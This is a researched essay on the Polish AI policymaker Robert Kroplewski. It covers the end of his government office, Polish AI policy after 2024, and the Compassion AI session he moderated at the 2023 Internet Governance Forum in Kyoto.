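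These titles can all be right. The OECD profile places him at the prime minister's chancellery, which housed the digital affairs staff from October 2020 to April 2023, and mentions an OECD working party that dates from early 2022, so it describes roughly the same period as the Białystok form. The simplest reading is that he managed one project, the digital platform, and at some point also ran a department. "CEO" would then be a generous translation of "manager", not evidence that he headed the foundation. Settling the matter would require the foundation's own records.

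The OECD profile also lists him as coordinator of the Polish delegation to the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts, and as co-chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance. The second role gives some support to the Instytut Sobieskiego's statement that he was the working party's vice-chair, although a list of its officers would be better evidence.

Kroplewski helped write a policy that assigned tasks to two public bodies where he held, or would soon hold, paid or senior positions. Any Polish AI policy would probably have included both, and there is no sign that he gained improperly.

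### The end of his office

Instytut Sobieskiego gives 2016 to 2024 as Kroplewski's time as plenipotentiary. However, an audit published in 2025 by Poland's state auditor, the Najwyższa Izba Kontroli (NIK), states that the minister dismissed the plenipotentiary for the information society on 21 December 2023. The audit, *Zapewnienie dostępu obywateli wykluczonych cyfrowo do środków publicznych*, examined the ministry's work for people without digital skills or access. Its passage on the dismissal does not name the plenipotentiary, but every profile of Kroplewski from the period places him in that office.

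Krzysztof Gawkowski had become minister eight days earlier, when the government changed. He told the auditors that he wanted specialised units of the ministry, above all its Centre for Digital Skills Development, rather than plenipotentiaries, to handle the digital society and digital exclusion. On the same day he dismissed the plenipotentiary for relations with organisations that promote digital skills. He did not criticise Kroplewski in his explanation to the auditors.

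The Council of Europe's list of participants for its AI committee's meeting in late January 2024 still describes Kroplewski as the minister's plenipotentiary, which conflicts with the auditors' date for the end of his office. Perhaps the ministry had not yet replaced him as its delegate and the secretariat reused his old title, which might also explain the "2024" in his profile. The auditors' date is safer because they cite the ministry's decisions for the office's history.

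NIK also judged that the digital affairs minister had not adequately supervised the two plenipotentiaries, one of whom was Kroplewski. The audit covers 2021 to 2024, when four people in turn were responsible for digital affairs and the ministry was absorbed into the prime minister's chancellery for two and a half years. Kroplewski reported directly to whoever was minister, so he seems to have had considerable freedom but little help in making his work part of the ministry's business. The finding concerns the ministers' oversight in a field other than AI and does not assess his drafting.

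The post formally remained after Kroplewski's tenure until Gawkowski abolished it with the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji order of 29 October 2025. The order also abolished seven other plenipotentiaries' offices, for matters such as international cooperation, digital payments and the government's mObywatel app.

### Polish AI policy since 2024

In February 2024 Gawkowski appointed a new team of advisers called PL/AI. The idea for the team came from Miron Mironiuk, the founder of the company Cosmose AI. Poland Weekly's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Team for Poland* lists seven members, mostly engineers and company founders, and Kroplewski is not among them. The emphasis had moved from principles to applications, and the team's task was to recommend uses of AI in ten areas of state activity, such as speeding up simple official decisions and finding contradictions in regulations.

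In November 2024 the government announced an AI fund of one billion złoty, about EUR 235 million, and an AI Council. The council was to bring together the ministries of digital affairs, education and defence with the state bodies that distribute public money for AI, and to write guidelines on safe and ethical use. It is unclear what happened to the council afterwards. When a member of parliament asked in March 2026 whether the government planned a strong central body of this kind, Dariusz Standerski (2026), a secretary of state at the digital affairs ministry, replied that its minister would coordinate AI policy, without mentioning the council.

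The successor to the 2020 policy is Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r*, a draft that the ministry prepared for adoption by the Council of Ministers. It has five goals: a coordinated AI ecosystem, a population with practical AI skills, an efficient state, wide use in business, and human-centred, trustworthy AI. Several targets for 2030 are easy to measure:

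- AI computing power in the national research network PLGrid rises from 3 to 40 exaflops.
- At least 30 per cent of Poles have more than basic skills in using AI.
- At least 80 per cent of bodies with public tasks use AI tools.
- At least 1,000 public bodies have tried out the PLLuM language model.

The figures for business are less consistent. One passage of the draft projects that 6.8 per cent of firms will use AI in 2030, against a target of 10 per cent. Standerski said the share was already 8.7 per cent in 2025 and gave the 2030 target as 34 per cent. If both figures measure the same thing, the share had passed the 2030 projection before the government adopted the document.

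The draft still uses the OECD's 2019 principles as a guide and has a separate chapter on trustworthy AI. The international texts that Kroplewski's team brought into Polish policy have therefore outlasted his office, although by now EU law would have kept most of these ideas in place without him.

On 1 April 2026 Standerski said the policy was still awaiting adoption. In June the business group AI Chamber was asking for tax relief for firms that adopt AI and a short operational plan that entrepreneurs could understand, according to Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026). As far as is known, the policy was still a draft in early December 2026.

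Other parts of the new system have moved faster. The government adopted a digitalisation strategy to 2035 in June 2026 (Interia Biznes, *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa*). On 11 June the Sejm passed an act that applies the EU's AI Act in Poland. It creates a supervisory commission, lets firms test systems in regulatory "sandboxes" and gives citizens a right to complain about breaches (Rzeczpospolita, *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI*, 2026). The president had signed the act by late July (Interia Biznes, *Koniec z inwigilacją przez AI*). On 18 September the Sejm chose Pamela Krzypkowska, a former head of the ministry's research and innovation department, to chair the commission. She wants it to deal first with labelling deepfakes (Rzeczpospolita, *Sejm*, 2026).

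Kroplewski has no visible part in any of this. Instytut Sobieskiego still describes his work at the Future Industry Platform as ongoing, on a page last revised in 2024 or later. Apart from his campaign for Compassion AI, no speech, article or new appointment of his from 2025 or 2026 has turned up so far. Little from Polish conferences and trade journals appears online, so he may have been more active than this suggests.

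## The campaign for Compassion AI

On 12 October 2023, ten weeks before the minister dismissed him, Kroplewski moderated a 90-minute "town hall" he had organised on "Compassion AI" at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto. Compassion AI is a new proposal that people should design AI around compassion as well as safety and human oversight. The IGF is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss internet policy but take no binding decisions.

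The forum published two records of the session. One is an uncorrected caption file, IGF's *Impact the Future* (2023), which garbles many names and some whole sentences. The other, also titled *Impact the Future* (2023), combines the official programme with a written report. The report is easier to read but less independent, because its rapporteur, Damian Ciachorowski, belonged to GAIA, the group promoting the idea. The report's description of Kroplewski as "a key figure in AI policy" therefore probably came from an ally.

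### GAIA and the Virtual Florence workshops

GAIA, the Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance, is an organisation in Warsaw. Edi Pyrek, a Polish writer and lecturer, created it with David Hanson, whose company Hanson Robotics makes the humanoid robot Sophia, according to ManageVirtually's *Meeting Summary* (2025), a report on one of Pyrek's talks. Pyrek said in Kyoto that GAIA was founded in 2020 and launched publicly in 2021, during preparations for that year's IGF. Poland hosted that forum, and Kroplewski may have come across the group through it, though this is a guess. Second Renaissance's *Global Artificial Intelligence Alliance (GAIA)*, a directory entry, lists its size as four to ten people. GAIA describes itself there as an "impact start-up" that studies privacy, bias and accountability and wants to develop empathetic algorithms.

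Neither Pyrek nor Hanson named Kroplewski as a founder. Instytut Sobieskiego's profile lists him as head of the GAIA think tank and co-author of the CompassionAI project. The profile does not say when he headed GAIA, and no GAIA document confirming that he did has been found. In Kyoto, he seems to have introduced Pyrek as the person who had developed the idea with him, which gives some support to the claim of co-authorship.

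In his opening talk, Pyrek said that GAIA invites experts to workshops called Virtual Florence and divides them into four groups covering business, politics and the media, technology and science, and spirituality, in which he included psychology and the arts. (The captions attribute the talk to Ciachorowski, but Kroplewski thanks "Edi" for it.) Pyrek said GAIA brings in this range of experts because IT specialists should not decide the future of AI by themselves.

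At the first workshop, in Warsaw, participants wrote a definition of compassion and a model of how people and AI affect each other. The model includes fear because Pyrek thinks frightened people cannot act well. Kroplewski interrupted Pyrek to explain it more simply, saying the two tasks were to help people turn their fear into compassion and to redesign AI systems so they could express compassion. Pyrek said this explanation was better than his own.

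The participants in a second workshop, in 2023, included an android. The workshop led to a competition for developers to build a game-like platform that would teach people to treat one another and nature well. According to the programme for Kyoto, the competition's results would be presented there, but neither record of the session names a winner.

### Whose views he gave

The programme lists Kroplewski as an organiser and the on-site moderator for GAIA, and as a speaker for the Polish digital ministry. He introduced himself by citing his government responsibility for the information society, and spoke of what "we" policymakers had found difficult. A listener could easily have taken Compassion AI for a Polish government position.

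Compassion AI was probably not a Polish government position. No known ministry document adopts the idea, and Kroplewski referred to it as his own approach. The first question from the floor also came from a government representative, apparently a Polish one, who asked what the panel meant by "compassionate". He would hardly have needed to ask if his government had agreed on the concept. Kroplewski most likely gave his own views and GAIA's, with some added weight from his office. He did not hide his double role, since the programme printed both affiliations, but the captions do not show him telling the audience when he was speaking for each.

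### His argument

Kroplewski started from the view that practice lagged behind ethical principles. Experts had written many papers on responsible AI, but companies could still use whatever resources they had to scale up their business models. He seems to have blamed utilitarian thinking for this, although the captions have a different word.

That reading fits a talk he had given three years earlier. In the slides, titled *Autonomia kontra automatyzacja* ("Autonomy versus automation"), Kroplewski (2020) drew on the Polish historian Feliks Koneczny to sort ethical systems by civilisation. He assigned humanism, individualism, freedom and diversity to Europe, utilitarianism and "economisation" to North America, and exclusion, tribal ties and assimilation to the whole of Africa. Corporations, in his view, dealt in services and not in values. These labels are too broad to describe anyone's ethics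 well, but they show that he already saw AI ethics as a contest between value systems, and commerce as one of the competing forces.

In Kyoto he then reviewed the texts of the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, the Council of Europe and NATO, most of which he had worked on. He said policymakers had begun with control and supervision, especially human oversight of AI systems, and had then moved on to stewardship, a wider responsibility for how AI develops and what it does. He said they had not yet reached care, and suggested that compassion should come next.

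Oversight and stewardship appeared together in the OECD's 2019 principles. Kroplewski's own slides from 2020 present those principles as rules for the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI, and the principles also provide for human intervention where necessary. His sequence therefore works better as an argument about what should come next than as a history.

He said "oneness in diversity" was still missing, presumably meaning that people and other living things belong together despite their differences. He called this idea the basis of his approach to Compassion AI but did not explain how it would change a particular system or rule.

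He offered a "compass" for conflicts between values, with three points: individual dignity, well-being and the avoidance of harm. He credited it to UNESCO, and in his 2020 slides he had attributed the same three values to the draft by UNESCO's expert group. However, when Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who had chaired that group, listed the final Recommendation's values and principles later in the session, the three did not appear as a set. She listed dignity alongside human rights, and "do no harm" alongside proportionality. The compass looks like Kroplewski's own selection from UNESCO's material.

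It also does not settle the hardest cases, in which the three values conflict. If a care home wants to monitor a confused resident by camera, well-being and the avoidance of harm may favour the camera while dignity counts against it. Kroplewski neither ranked the values nor explained how to weigh them.

His last point came from the OECD's first principle, that AI should benefit people and the planet. He stressed the "and", arguing that an AI system should not serve one at the expense of the other. He also wanted small companies, scientists and policymakers to take part in developing AI, so that its benefits would not go only to a few giant companies.

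### How his views had changed

In August 2019, Kroplewski had talked about ethical AI in more commercial terms in an interview with Maciej Chojnowski, titled "Trust can be sold", on the website Sztuczna Inteligencja. He presented it as Europe's product, for example a smart vacuum cleaner or refrigerator that its owner could trust. A test would check whether makers and users had followed the rules in design, deployment and use. Kroplewski also co-led the team for the government's draft AI policy, which was published four days after the interview and also planned a pilot ethics test.

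By November 2020 he was more interested in human autonomy. Kroplewski wrote that AI processes information but cannot think, and that a robot that follows procedures cannot form a real social relationship, even with self-learning software. He added that people had made no noticeable progress in understanding AI. He saw the central challenge as how human autonomy would fare against learning machines.

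It is not obvious how a machine that cannot form a relationship could express compassion. Kroplewski could have answered that the compassion belongs to the people who design and use the system, and in Kyoto he did at times put human compassion first. But he also endorsed the plan to redesign AI so that it could express compassion itself. He may have changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though he did not say so.

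### What the other speakers meant

Pyrek thought AI could become the most dangerous thing in the world, but that it was also humanity's only hope if it was decentralised and based on compassion. He argued that compassion was the right foundation because all religions and civilisations share it.

Hanson defined compassion as the appreciation of life, including its diversity, its history and what people do not yet understand about it. He was more cautious about machines than Pyrek was. He told the audience that the language models of 2023 could behave as if they cared but did not actually care. He wanted AI that would help people care more and might one day be capable of caring itself. He also wanted a shared pool of data and AI that people would join by licensing their data, instead of having companies take it.

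Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, spoke by recorded video and gave the most developed account. She distinguished negative duties to do no harm from positive duties to protect vulnerable people from harm. In her view, compassionate AI ethics would give people ethical entitlements and place positive duties on everyone who researches, designs, deploys or uses AI. On privacy, for example, she argued that people can decide freely whether to sign a consent form only if others have taken steps to make that choice real, such as giving them access to their own data.

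Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, answered the technical question. He thought language models had made compassionate AI conceivable for the first time, because they could imitate an understanding of text well enough. He imagined a mathematical operator combining empathy, positive human values and the upkeep of social ties. Engineers could add it as a layer on top of existing software to steer its decisions. Since then, developers have mostly trained the behavior they want into the models themselves, often from written statements of values, and added separate filters around them. These methods can make a system behave considerately, but they do not settle whether it cares, which was Hanson's question.

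### Questions from the audience

The government representative asked where compassion ends. He questioned whether it would still be compassionate to use AI to alter the genes of sheep to cure cancer in humans, since that would help people but not the sheep. He doubted that something should count as compassionate just because it helps humanity develop.

Kroplewski replied that people first needed to work on their own compassion, and he repeated his principle that humans and the planet belong together. Hanson pointed to the ethics boards that review animal experiments by weighing harms against benefits. He added that researchers might one day replace the animals with computer simulations but did not yet know how. Pyrek suggested that AI might create a "super compassion" that would give a completely different answer from today's.

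None of them said whether the experiment would be acceptable. Hanson came closest, but the review boards he described already exist and work without Compassion AI. Pyrek would leave the question to a future machine, but its makers would first have to decide what counts as compassion. The sheep were a fair test of a principle meant to cover all living things, and the panel had no method for dealing with them.

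A participant from the OECD asked whether AI's compassion is limited by that of humans, particularly the people with enough money to develop it. Grobelnik agreed. He estimated that fewer than ten places in the world could build such systems and said that large technology companies controlled the field, although he hoped this would change. Kroplewski responded that new approaches to compassion were possible, but did not address the point about money. If a few companies decide how AI behaves, a shared definition of compassion matters only if they accept it or the law requires them to.

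Another questioner, who worked on preventing child sexual abuse at a Polish research institute, asked how children would have a say, given that generative AI can now produce abuse images. Hanson answered that trustworthy "guardians" from many backgrounds should protect children and give them a voice. He did not explain who would choose these guardians. The last question was about the pressure that quarterly earnings reports put on American companies. In the written report, Kroplewski answers it by suggesting more responsible business practices, but the captions show only a short, unclear remark that the United States had begun some such process.

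### Can compassion guide design or law?

Speakers at the session defined compassion in several ways but did not agree on one definition. Hanson spoke of appreciating life. In his closing remarks, Kroplewski called compassion the next step after empathy, something people both understand and do, and linked it to appreciating others. The written report combines these ideas into an appreciation of the lives of humans and other beings "in the state of oneness in diversity". Pyrek mentioned the definition from the first workshop but did not read it out.

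Other advocates differ too. Five scholars who proposed compassionate AI in the journal *Theology and Science* compared how several traditions understand compassion, and AI & Faith's *Compassionate AI and the Alignment Problem* summarises the results. Christian thought following Thomas Aquinas treats compassion as a virtuous act of charity, while Islam treats it as a divine quality that emphasises giving. Buddhism distinguishes it from pity, and scientists analyse its cognitive, emotional and motivational parts. Engineers would still have to choose a version, even if Pyrek is right that compassion is found everywhere.

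In *The world needs compassionate AI* (2026), the Indian children's rights campaigner and Nobel laureate Kailash Satyarthi defines compassion as recognising another's suffering as one's own and being moved to relieve it. This definition is more usable because it at least identifies a problem to look for and an action to take. It also makes him sceptical of anything like Grobelnik's layer, and he argues that developers must put compassion at the core of a system's design because they cannot add it once the system is in use.

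Even this definition would not give a designer enough guidance. If a hospital uses AI to help allocate scarce intensive-care beds, the designer needs to know whether to favour the sickest patients, those most likely to recover or those who have waited longest, and compassion for all of them does not settle this. A legislator would also have to specify who owes the duty, how to test whether they have met it, and what the remedy is if they have not. Kroplewski had wanted such a test for trustworthy products in 2019, but he proposed none for compassion.

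Much of the rest is already in the texts he helped prepare. The EU expert group's guidelines, for instance, include other sentient beings among those developers should consider, and UNESCO's Recommendation covers dignity and ecosystems. The overlap is easy to see in the programme for Kyoto, which claims that Compassion AI would advance targets ranging from teacher training to early warning of health risks. In nearly every case it would do so by supplying information, analysis or tools, as any well-made AI system might.

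Ruttkamp-Bloem's positive duty to protect vulnerable people is the proposal most likely to be new. Many existing AI rules require companies to avoid certain harms, and a general duty to help would go further. But her example was privacy, where EU data protection law already gives people rights over consent and access. To show that compassion adds a duty, its advocates would need an example that current law does not cover, and none of the speakers in Kyoto gave one.

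### The two proposals and what became of them

Kroplewski closed the session with two calls to action. The first concerned the Sustainable Development Goals, adopted by UN member states in 2015 as targets for 2030. According to the captions, he wanted to give UNESCO's Recommendation priority "over" the goals. The written call to action is instead for a revision of the goals that would prioritise the Recommendation within them. The written version is more plausible, since several speakers had just praised the goals and he was speaking in a second language. It was still very ambitious, because governments would have had to reopen an agreement among all UN members with seven years left to run, and a session at the IGF could not start that process.

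Kroplewski's second proposal was an "AI compassion bridge charter". He called it a "bridge" because he wanted it to close gaps left by existing recommendations and resolutions. He invited individuals and international organisations to write it, with help from a larger network of AI guardians, and wanted it done within a year. Earlier in the session, another speaker, Tom Eddington, had argued for an AI charter modelled on the Earth Charter, an international statement of environmental and social principles. He said the AI charter could guide companies as they worked out how to make money from AI. Kroplewski did not say what his own charter would contain or who would be expected to sign it.

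No text of the charter has been found, nor any report that the AI Impact Summit to which Pyrek had also invited the audience took place in Salzburg from 6 to 8 March 2024. A small meeting or an unfinished draft could have left little trace online, so the lack of records does not prove that the summit was cancelled or the charter abandoned. By March 2024 Kroplewski had lost his government post, which had given him the easiest way to interest other governments in a charter.

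GAIA continued, with no visible success on either proposal. Pyrek was still its "Visionary Officer" in June 2025, according to ManageVirtually. In 2026, Satyarthi presented "compassionate AI" to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, the annual conference where GAIA had launched its network of guardians three years earlier. His essay on the subject mentions neither GAIA nor Kroplewski.
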